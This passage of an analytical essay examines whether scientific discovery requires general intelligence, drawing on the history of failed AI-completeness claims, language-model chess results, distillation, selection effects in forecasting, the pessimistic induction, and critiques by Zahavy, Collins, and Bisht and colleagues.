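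That standard misleadingly makes the models look more general than people. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so their scores would rise together even if each ability had a separate cause. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for later models, many of them built for step-by-step reasoning. This may mean abilities have begun to separate, but the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer himself calls such results provisional.

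### Language models at chess

A general system can be much weaker at chess than a narrow one. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, held a knockout tournament for eight general-purpose language models, which had to choose their moves without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost its match because it repeatedly proposed illegal moves. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, guessed from the final that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player.

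Chess ratings convert into expected scores. A player rated A can expect to score, per game against a player rated B,

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 would score about one point in 10,000 games against someone rated 2,800, and the best engines are stronger than any human. The formula is unreliable for such large differences, but the stronger side would clearly win.

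More general language models were not always better at chess. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, against the engine Stockfish at reduced strength and estimated its rating at about 1,750. The older model was much less capable than o3 at most other tasks. The two models' ratings come from very different methods, so the exact gap between them means little.

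In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, only to evaluate chess moves. It had 270 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess without searching ahead. The language models were therefore weak at chess because they had much less of the right training, not because of a limit in the transformer design.

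These results fit Drexler's distinction between learning and competence, and they confirm that chess doesn't require a general system. They are weaker evidence that language models lack general intelligence, because most intelligent people play chess badly too. A language model can also run Stockfish or write a simple engine, and later models may play much better unaided.

### Small models and distilled copies

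Small specialised models can also match general ones on some language tasks. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues had PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, write out reasons for its answers. They then trained a model with 770 million parameters to produce both the answers and the reasons. The small model beat PaLM on a benchmark that involves judging whether one statement follows from another, after training on only 80 per cent of the available examples. PaLM was given just a few examples of the task in its prompt.

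A benchmark of this kind has a fixed form, which suits specialized systems. Translation is more demanding, and the 2025 results were mixed. NLLB, which was built for translation, did much worse than Gemini, but Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small language model trained further for translation, did better than Gemini from English into Chinese.

Hsieh and colleagues used a form of distillation, in which engineers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the standard version in 2015. The teacher gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

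pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a number called the temperature. Suppose that for a photograph of a husky the teacher scores "husky" 5, "wolf" 2 and "lorry" 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 1 per cent, so the student learns little except that the answer is "husky". At T = 5 they are about 52, 29 and 19 per cent, so the student also learns that a husky looks more like a wolf than like a lorry, which a plain label would not show.

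Suppose engineers distil a general model into one that translates as well as professionals but can do nothing else. The distilled model would refute the claim that translation is AI-complete, because that claim is about what a system must have to do the task. It wouldn't matter that a general model was used to train it, just as it doesn't matter that AlphaGo was first trained on human games.

A narrow student model trained on a general model's outputs would not show that anyone could have built the student without the general model. That is the more important question for somebody who wants to know whether machines will do science before AGI exists, because the student can't exist before its teacher. But the use of a general teacher doesn't show that one was necessary either. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network on evaluations from Stockfish, which is as narrow as the network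 itself.

Engineers would also have to check that the copy is narrow. A language model trained further for translation may still be able to summarise a contract or explain a joke, even if its makers advertise it only as a translator. A student model that matches its teacher on ordinary texts may do worse on unusual ones, where broad knowledge helps most.

### Strict and loose definitions of AGI

Much of the disagreement about the third premise comes from differing definitions of AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match humans across the whole range of abilities, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the models tested in 2025 fail that standard because their abilities are so uneven. It adds that the definition leaves open whether a system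 that performs only when prompted would qualify. By a looser definition, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AGI already exists. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Under a strict definition of AGI, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, no system with a published score is an AGI, and the third premise probably holds for every task in the record. The claim that translation needs AGI has then failed wherever machines match professional translators. But the systems that match them are among the broadest ever built. Their success suggests that a system short of AGI, perhaps only slightly short, could do scientific research, though it gives little reason to expect this of a program limited to chemistry.

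If AGI is defined loosely, language models qualify, and the third premise fails for open-ended language tasks, except where a truly narrow copy does equally well. The remaining failed claims are about chess, Go and a few tests with a fixed form, such as the Winograd schemas. This makes the track-record argument much weaker, but the claim it targets also matters much less in practice, because if AGI already exists, people can accept that science needs it and still expect machines to do science soon.

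The argument fails if its proponent changes the definition of AGI partway through, using a strict one to reject the claim that translation needs general intelligence and then concluding that a narrow system will probably do science. A system can fall short of AGI in the strict sense and still be competent at thousands of unrelated tasks, so it isn't necessarily narrow.

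## Selection effects in the record of failed claims

The fourth premise of the track-record argument, that the known cases fairly represent all AI-completeness claims, is probably false, because for most of AI's history such a claim could be refuted but not confirmed.

### Why the resolved claims are all failures

A single narrow system that does a task at human level refutes the claim that the task needs general intelligence. Nothing can confirm the claim while no general system exists, because a task that no machine can do may need general intelligence, or engineers may not have found the right method yet.

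Suppose people have made 50 AI-completeness claims, of which 20 are true and 30 false, and narrow systems have so far refuted 18 of the false ones. The record then contains 18 resolved claims, all of them failures. But 20 of the 32 open claims, or 62.5 per cent, are true, so an open claim in this example is more likely to be true than false.

Other numbers would fit the same 18 failures. If all 50 claims were false and engineers had got round to only 18 of the tasks, the list of results would look identical. The failures establish only a minimum, that at least 36 per cent of the claims are false. To estimate the total, one has to know what share of false claims engineers manage to refute in the time available. If that share is r, then

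number of false claims ≈ number of refuted claims / r

If r is 0.6, 30 of the 50 claims are false, and if r is 0.36, all of them are. Nobody knows r, which surely varies by task. It is probably high for board games, which attract programmers and have a clear way to check success, and low for jobs that few people have tried to automate.

### What broadly capable models change

Now suppose that language models count as general systems, and that they can do 15 of the 20 tasks that really need general intelligence. They can also do 8 of the 12 tasks whose claims are false but not yet refuted. The 50 claims then divide as follows:

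| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow system does the task | 0 | 18 |
| Only general systems do the task | 15 | 8 |
| No machine does the task | 5 | 4 |

Counting every solved task as a failed claim gives 41 failures in 50, but 15 of those claims are true. It would also be a mistake to count all 23 tasks in the middle row as confirmations, because 8 of those claims are false. A narrow system could still solve those tasks, perhaps as a distilled copy of a general one.

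A claim that a task needs general intelligence can now gain some support if a narrow system falls short on the task despite having the same data and computing power as a general one. Nobody could make that comparison before general systems existed.

The table also depends on the definition of AGI. Under a strict definition that excludes today's models, all 23 successes in the middle row would count as refutations, and the 15 "true" claims could not have been true.

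### Other biases in the record

Failed claims make better stories, so people still retell Hofstadter's forecast about chess but have little reason to write about a claim that has held up for forty years. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive show some evidence of similar selection. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide, compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later. The comparison was "very cursory", but it is plausible that, as the guide suggests, people rarely write books about how exciting things will not happen for a while. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie suggested that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, although several public predictions from before 1980 gave dates that have since passed.

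Critics also make vague remarks more precise in hindsight. Some of this is necessary, because nobody can test a remark that is too vague to be wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of an argument. Lucas argued that no machine is equivalent to a mind, for example, and they take from this the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They warn that stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute is an old debating trick.

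Their study of the futurist Ray Kurzweil suggests that a forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who does the scoring. They split the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers assessed in random order. The volunteers' judgements were "true" or "weakly true" 42 per cent of the time. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

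Forecasts that a task will take a long time often end up on lists of failed AI-completeness claims. One example is Piet Hut's forecast that Go would take computers a hundred years. Dreyfus's predictions are harder to classify. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that ambiguous language would defeat the programs of the day. He also suggested, wrongly, that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do. He did not claim in any of these predictions that a particular task needed general intelligence, and he later denied having called any achievement impossible. Armstrong and colleagues go by what he wrote in 1965 instead of his denial, because people tend to misremember their failed predictions as correct.

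Relabelling hides failed claims. Once a program can do part of what people called "seeing", people rename that part "image classification" and use "seeing" for whatever is left. A historian who searches for failed claims about seeing may then find none.

The usual lists also leave out tasks that machines mastered but that no one had made a well-known claim about. Programs overtook the best players at draughts in 1994, Othello in 1997, Scrabble in 2006 and two-player no-limit poker in 2017. These cases don't belong in a count of failed claims, but leaving them out makes experts look like worse judges than they are. An expert who thought that chess needed general intelligence but draughts did not was right about one of the two games. These cases also support the track-record argument, because they show how much narrow systems can do.

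Nobody has measured how large any of these biases is. Relabelling makes the people who judged these tasks look more accurate than they were, and the other biases make them look less accurate.

### Claims that are still standing

Housework is the clearest example of a task that machines still do badly. To do a cleaner's or a cook's work in any home, a robot would have to find things in unfamiliar cupboards, handle wet glasses and soft fruit, and notice that a child had left a toy on the stove.

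In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they often made mistakes. That October, 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO, with remote human operators to guide it through chores it had not learned. In January 2026, Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, by its account without human control. These are the companies' own demonstrations, and a robot that succeeds in one kitchen on video may fail in another.

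Unrestricted driving is also only partly solved. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in areas and conditions that their operators have approved.

Expert systems coped badly with unexpected situations. Current language models do much better, although they still make mistakes that a person would not. The claim that this ability needs general intelligence may be true simply by definition, because dealing with whatever comes up is close to what "general intelligence" means. Counting it as a success for AI-completeness claims would be misleading, as would counting Hut's forecast as a failure.

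### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts comparatively easily, but that it was very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Armstrong and colleagues write that high-level reasoning needs very little computation, while basic perception and movement need an enormous amount. Moravec argued that our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that natural selection had made these skills so efficient that we use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent and takes us effort, so we overestimate how hard it is.

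The organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, made a bad prediction in 1955. They proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the organisers had no reason at the time to suspect that parsing English was much harder than the mathematics computers could already do.

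The paradox also affects which claims people make. People who judge difficulty by human effort will say that chess needs general intelligence, but it won't occur to them to say the same about picking up a chess piece. If tasks that take people effort are often easier for machines, AI-completeness claims will have concentrated on tasks where they were likely to fail. Scientific discovery involves much effortful reasoning, so a critic can argue that calling it AI-complete is another such mistake. A defender can answer that an experimenter also needs hands, eyes and a sense of when something looks wrong.

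The robots of 2025 and 2026 weaken the paradox without removing it. Many of them run on models trained first on text and images and then on recordings of robot movements. If such robots become reliable, that will show that part of the old difficulty was a shortage of suitable data, since the web contains billions of sentences but few records of how much force to use on a wet glass. Even if they don't, it won't follow that housework needs general intelligence, since even a cat can cross a cluttered shelf without knocking anything over.

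### What the forecasting studies measure

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the 95 put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed.

No forecast in that collection could yet have come true, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Forecasts could only have failed, like one of AI by 1980, or still be open, like one of AI by 2050. AI-completeness claims have the same asymmetry, but here optimists made the failed predictions. The people who expected AI soon and the people who thought chess needed general intelligence made opposite mistakes, so their records cannot simply be added together.

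The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that one spreadsheet column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. In Armstrong's revised figures, 54 per cent of forecasts by researchers working on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers, 47 per cent of those by futurists and 13 per cent of the rest.

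These studies concern dates, so they bear on AI-completeness only indirectly. The most relevant part is Armstrong and Sotala's summary of research on expert judgement, which found that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique ones without it. Someone who calls a task AI-complete may wait decades to find out whether it is, and so has little chance to improve with practice. That is a reason to give such judgements less weight, including current ones about science. But this isn't enough to support the track-record argument, because if a judge is unreliable, one should return to what one would have believed without them, not adopt the opposite view.

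Surveys avoid some of the selection in public statements, though MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, thought most of the early ones had rather strong sampling bias. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The table compares some of the median answers with what happened.

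| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Angry Birds at championship level | 2019 | Still below human level in 2020 |
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Beat top professionals with two players in 2017 and six in 2019 |
| Beating people at StarCraft | 2022 | Above nearly all ranked players in 2019 |
| Folding laundry as well as an average worker | 2022 | Not by then |
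| Winning the Putnam mathematics competition | After 2046 | Near-perfect score on a past paper in 2025 |

The researchers erred in both directions. They expected robots to fold laundry decades before a machine could win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, but the Putnam result came first. The Chinese company DeepSeek achieved the 2025 score on the 2024 exam, which was already public. Even researchers who knew about Moravec's paradox may have underestimated it.

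The survey does contain some implicit judgements about whether a task needs general intelligence. The researchers' median forecast was four years for a machine poker champion and 45 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who held both views was in effect denying, correctly, that poker needs anything like full human ability. The inference is only rough, because the two medians may come from different people, and because a machine could have general intelligence long before it was cheaper than people at everything.

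### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have debated a similar argument for decades. Scientific realists say that successful theories are probably at least roughly true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981) answered in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of once-successful theories that were false. The list, which Stathis Psillos reproduces, begins with the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy and the humoral theory of medicine. Laudan thought there were half a dozen such theories for every once-successful theory that still seems to describe real things. This argument is called the pessimistic induction, and people often take it to show that today's successful theories are probably false too.

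A list of striking failures can give a very different impression from a random sample. In one random sample of 40 theories from a set of 124, scientists had abandoned only 15 per cent. That figure depends on where the 124 came from, just as Laudan's depends on where his theories came from.

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the inference would fail even if Laudan had his history right. Most past theories may have been false, in which case false theories could outnumber true ones among the successes even if success was a good sign of truth. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate the point with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will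 be ill. The test is good, but about 98 per cent of its positive results are wrong because the disease is rare.

Experts on AI could likewise have good judgement even though nearly all their claims fail. Suppose they recognise every task that needs general intelligence but wrongly include 5 per cent of the tasks that don't. If one task in 1,000 needs it, they will make about 51 claims for every 1,000 tasks, and about 50 of those claims will be false.

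This doesn't help someone who thinks science needs general intelligence if discovery belongs to the same population of tasks, because the claim that discovery is AI-complete would still have only one chance in 51 of being true. It helps only if claims that a task is AI-complete are true more often now than they were in the past. Magnus and Callender similarly point out that the pessimistic induction about scientific theories works only if the share of true theories is about the same now as in the past.

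The share may have changed for AI, because engineers have already solved many of the easier tasks and anyone who makes an AI-completeness claim today knows what happened with chess. But people could have said something similar at each earlier stage, such as when Go was the hard game that remained after chess. Defenders who now restrict the claim to open-ended tasks are also choosing that restriction after seeing which claims failed.

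Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, discusses another difficulty, which the philosopher Marc Lange called the turnover fallacy. The membership of a company's ten-member board could change 240 times in ten years because one seat kept changing hands while the other nine members stayed. A new member who heard only the total could not infer that most of the board would soon be gone. Similarly, a long series of failed claims about board games may be weak evidence about translation or science. Saatsi thinks Laudan's argument escapes this objection because Laudan was attacking the inference from success to truth, not predicting which theories scientists would replace. The track-record argument does make a prediction about a particular claim, so the objection applies to it.

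Realists also reply that parts of old theories often survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* treats this possibility as central to the debate. Parts of some pessimistic claims about AI have survived too. Bar-Hillel was right that machines would need knowledge to translate, although he was wrong that they could not acquire it.

Doctors can check a test for infection because infected people eventually develop symptoms, but Magnus and Callender observe that true theories show no further sign of being true. In this respect, AI-completeness claims are easier to settle than theories but harder than diagnoses. A narrow system's success may expose a false claim, but there is never an equally clear sign that a claim is true.

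Magnus and Callender conclude that such "wholesale" arguments, which are meant to settle every case at once, achieve little without base rates. They prefer "retail" arguments about particular things, such as the evidence for atoms. A retail argument about whether science needs general intelligence would examine what discovery involves and what machines have managed so far.

### A fair register of claims

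Lewis thought that only a "thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful" could supply the missing base rates, and he recognised how hard it would be. A survey of AI-completeness claims would be more manageable, because the field is less than a century old. Its compilers would have to:

1. choose their sources before looking for claims, for example every paper in certain journals and conferences from 1950 onwards;
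2. search for the idea as well as the term "AI-complete", since Hofstadter and Bar-Hillel never used it;
3. include judgements that a task does *not* need general intelligence;
4. copy each claim word for word, with its date and the standard of performance it sets;
5. have people who don't know how the task turned out decide whether the claim is about necessity, delay or impossibility;
6. group claims that repeat one another or concern nearly the same task;
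7. record whether a narrow system, only a general system or no machine has met the standard, under each definition of AGI in common use.

Hiding the outcomes would be difficult, since almost everyone knows that computers now beat the best human players at chess. The compilers could remove the name of the task from each passage, though the context would sometimes reveal the task.

Anyone compiling the record would also have to decide what counts as one task. Saatsi objected to Lewis that nobody can say which failed scientific theories to count, or whether to include only those of eminent scientists or everything in the journals. Similarly, translation could count as one task or as a separate task for each pair of languages. The best the compilers could do is count in several ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

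Open claims need separate treatment, because recent ones have had less time to fail. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, and their solution is to work out the failure rate for each period using only the patients they followed through it. Suppose a register has 50 claims, all at least 20 years old, and narrow systems refuted 10 of them within 20 years. Of the 40 that survived, only 25 are old enough to have been followed for another 20 years, and 5 of those failed. The estimated share that survives 40 years is

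(1 − 10/50) × (1 − 5/25) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

About 36 per cent of claims fail within 40 years, compared with the 30 per cent found by dividing the 15 failures by 50. If failures then became rare, the reason might be that the surviving claims were true, or that engineers had stopped trying. The register would therefore also need a rough measure of how much work people had put into each task.

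## Arguments that scientific discovery needs general intelligence

We can't tell from the record of past claims whether science needs general intelligence, so it helps to look at what scientists do. Researchers have given several reasons to think current systems cannot make discoveries on their own, and most of these reasons concern only part of scientific work.

### The parts of a discovery

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, call discovery autonomous if a system completes a whole cycle of research without meaningful human involvement. Their running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that would carry ions through a battery in place of the usual liquid. The work has five parts:

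1. Choosing a question. Chemists might look for a material that conducts ions better, or for one that factories can make cheaply.
2. Forming a hypothesis. Someone suggests that a particular compound will conduct well, and why.
3. Testing it. Someone makes the compound and measures it.
4. Judging the result. A poor reading may mean that the compound conducts badly, or only that the electrodes made poor contact.
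5. Getting it accepted. Other researchers have to find the evidence good enough to rely on.

Acceptance of a discovery can take much longer than the rest of the process. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers believed no crystal could produce. Colleagues were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

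The claim that science needs general intelligence may be about one of these parts or about the whole chain. If one part needs general intelligence, so does the chain. The chain might need it even if no single part does, because something has to notice when a failed test is a reason to ask a different question. A narrow system that does one part shows only that this part doesn't need general intelligence.

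### Zahavy and the jump to new assumptions

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models can form a truly new hypothesis. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, induction extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy's case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and his argument runs as follows:

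1. A new theory rests on new basic assumptions. The most important one in general relativity was the equivalence principle, that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration.
2. Einstein could not have deduced this principle, because deduction needs assumptions to start from.
3. He could not have reached it by induction either, because hardly any data pointed to it. Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.
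4. He therefore reached it by abduction, and he did so by imagining a physical experience. He pictured someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down.
5. Language models have learned words without any physical experience behind them, so they cannot do this.

Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that models can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease.

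Critics have mostly attacked the link between abduction and physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics had no place for this assumption, and Planck reached it through mathematics, without imagining a fall or any other sensation. Balani and Panda simplify the history when they write that he had no data to compress. He had just found a formula that fitted new measurements and was looking for a way to derive it. But that correction makes Planck an even worse case for Zahavy, since researchers could give a language model both the measurements and the formula in writing.

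Balani and Panda still think that language models lack something, because they believe a system gives up a basic rule only when keeping it brings a physical penalty, and a model with fixed weights faces no such penalty. But they don't show that the penalty has to be physical. A program that must keep working until a proof checker accepts its answer also has to drop an assumption that keeps failing.

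They also report an objection by another critic, Zheng-Xin, that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This is weaker evidence than Planck's case, because quantum field theory did not exist in 1915 and Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach.

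*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) concludes that one documented example of this kind can refute the claim that abduction always needs a body, but can't show that a machine would perform abduction often or reliably. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested fourteen models on 259 problems in which the stated constraints ruled out the usual answer and allowed only one other. Several models correctly gave up the usual answer. However, the models were given these constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy.

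Zahavy's point about physical experience resembles Bar-Hillel's point about knowledge of the world. Both conclude that a machine must fail if it lacks something people use effortlessly, whether the feeling of falling or knowledge of a toy box's size. Bar-Hillel's argument turned out to be wrong because people had written enough about toy boxes and playpens for a model to learn what it needed. By 1907 people had also written plenty about falling, so a model could have learned those facts from text too. But translating Bar-Hillel's sentence required only a familiar meaning of a familiar word, whereas no text before 1907 stated Einstein's principle. A model would have had to combine the facts without being prompted, and current models often fail to do that even in translation.

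### Collins and the community of experts

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among physicists studying gravitational waves, thinks people look for scientific intelligence in the wrong place. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, an article of September 2026, locates it in groups and not in individual brains. His reasoning is roughly this:

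1. At the frontier of a science, researchers first have to agree on what to look for, what counts as data and what counts as a result.
2. They do this within small communities of experts, which invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw.
3. People learn to take part by immersion in the community, since much of what its members know is unwritten.
4. Language models learn from written text and do not belong to these communities.
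5. They therefore cannot make genuine discoveries at the frontier.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of unwritten knowledge. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that their kind of detector could not work. One of them said it was professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style seemed wrong.

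The second example is an early type of gas laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, but people only later understood why and wrote it down.

Collins allows that machines can discover things in what he calls closed spaces, where people have already settled the rules and the data. He counts much of molecular biology among these spaces, calling it "hypernormal" science because its researchers no longer disagree about the basic entities or methods. Collins and Thorne imagine putting a language model into a community of physicists to learn from their conversations, but they expect it would still lack the general training in physics that members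 get before they specialise.

Collins's own career suggests that immersion can achieve a lot without that training. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), he was holding technical conversations with the physicists by the late 1990s, although he was not one himself. He calls this ability interactional expertise. But Collins and Thorne say he still could not make some of the judgements the physicists made.

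They also argue that language models seem to get smarter mainly because people keep writing down more solutions or correcting the models by hand. That may explain why models now solve a puzzle that has been widely discussed online, but it is a less convincing explanation of GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions.

An outsider could also make a discovery and leave the community to name, check and accept it. Collins would probably object that nothing has been discovered until the community accepts it, since he prefers to say that Kepler's laws were "established". If that is what "discovery" means, a machine, like every human scientist, needs the community's help to complete one.

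Go experts' sense of which groups of stones were alive was also unwritten knowledge, and AlphaGo learned to make such judgements anyway. This counts against Collins's argument, but the difference between Go and physics supports it just as much. AlphaGo could learn from millions of finished games, each with a definite winner, while physicists who ignore a strange paper may not find out for decades whether they were right.

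### Four faults in current systems

Bisht and colleagues make a narrower argument, about systems that give a language model tools, memory and other models to criticise its work. They claim that four faults prevent such systems from doing autonomous research in the natural sciences:

1. People choose the problems, and they tend to choose ones that suit the machine because they are easy to measure.
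2. Published papers leave out practical know-how and failed experiments, so models trained on them never learn either.
3. Training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar ideas.
4. Most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, not a long investigation in which experiments change the researcher's mind.

They cite a study of 41.3 million papers as evidence of the first fault. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63 per cent. The battery example shows how this might happen. A program can search for compounds with high conductivity, but a chemist has to decide whether conductivity is what currently limits the field.

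In 2016 researchers trained a model on chemists' unpublished records, including failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then chose better conditions for new attempts than experienced chemists did. This suggests that training models on such records could supply some of the knowledge they lack.

Bisht and colleagues tested the third fault themselves. They gave twelve leading models the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. They then converted the hypotheses into vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For materials science, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. By another measure, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten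 from ten different models to only 3.6. How serious this is depends partly on how much ten human scientists' hypotheses would differ if they all read the same paper.

For the fourth fault, the paper cites an analysis of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent. These figures are the most worrying in the paper because they concern how agents judge results, and generating more hypotheses cannot replace that judgement.

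Bisht and colleagues argue that more published successes cannot teach a model about unpublished failures, so they disagree with people who expect larger models and better tools to solve these problems. But they do not consider AI scientists impossible, and they suggest repairs, including training against simulators, a public register of machine-proposed hypotheses, and a record of beliefs that a system updates throughout an investigation. They also exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds.

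Watson's failure in medicine supports the worry that a system that does well on questions with known answers may be poor at running an investigation. Watson is an imperfect comparison for today's agents because it could only produce short answers, while they can plan experiments, write programs and respond to results, even if they often respond badly.

### Missing abilities and the need for breadth

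Zahavy, Collins, and Bisht and colleagues each name something they say current systems lack. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that science needs general intelligence. Engineers can add a square root function to a calculator, for example, without making it any more able to hold a conversation.

Zahavy's own remedy, world models, is an addition of this sort. These are simulated environments in which a program can act, for example by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes that a language model call a separate module to picture a scene, much as models now call a search engine. If that worked, a physics program might gain the ability Zahavy has in mind and still be useless outside physics. Similarly, the repairs that Bisht and colleagues want could be made to a system that studies only battery materials.

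Collins comes closest to arguing that science needs general intelligence. He describes society as groups within groups, where people learn a natural language and a sense of truth and morality before they can join a specialist science. If nobody can learn a physicist's outlook without first acquiring most of an ordinary adult's, a machine that joined the community of physicists would need similarly broad abilities. But his account is about how people learn physics, and a machine may not have to learn it in the same order.

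The breadth argument is directly about generality:

1. Knowledge from any field may turn out to bear on an open scientific problem, and nobody can tell in advance which field it will be.
2. A system that can solve open problems must therefore be able to draw on every field.
3. A system that can draw on every field is a general system.

Many examples support the first premise. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* cites Darwin, who took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. Bisht and colleagues mention Claude Shannon, who combined probability theory with electrical engineering to found information theory. Einstein did not know the mathematics of curved spaces well enough, so he turned to his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

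The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Darwin needed some geology and economics, but not electrical engineering. Even if every field is useful to some discovery, each discovery may draw on only two or three. A system that, like most scientists, didn't have to be ready for every problem wouldn't need to know every field.

Grossmann's part also shows that one mind need not hold all the knowledge. A team can divide it, and so could a collection of specialised programs like those Drexler described. But somebody still has to recognise what is missing and where to find it. Einstein did not know the geometry, but he realised that he needed it. The need for that recognition is the best remaining reason to think that the whole chain needs breadth. It applies most strongly to unusual problems, since a program that looks for new crystals by a known method will rarely need ideas from a distant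 field such as economics.

People who call translation AI-complete similarly infer that a task needs general intelligence because it needs wide knowledge. That inference is weak for translation, since a narrow system can use wide knowledge just to choose words. It is stronger for science, where a researcher may have to calculate, design apparatus, write software and persuade colleagues in one project. Language models already have the breadth of knowledge, and Bisht and colleagues accept that they can connect distant fields. The breadth argument therefore gives a reason to expect that general systems will do science first, but it doesn't prove that they must.

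### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, who had expected computers to win at chess through selective search, also saw scientific discovery as search. In the account he developed with Pat Langley and others, scientists search through possible laws using heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest where to look next, and need no special faculty of insight.

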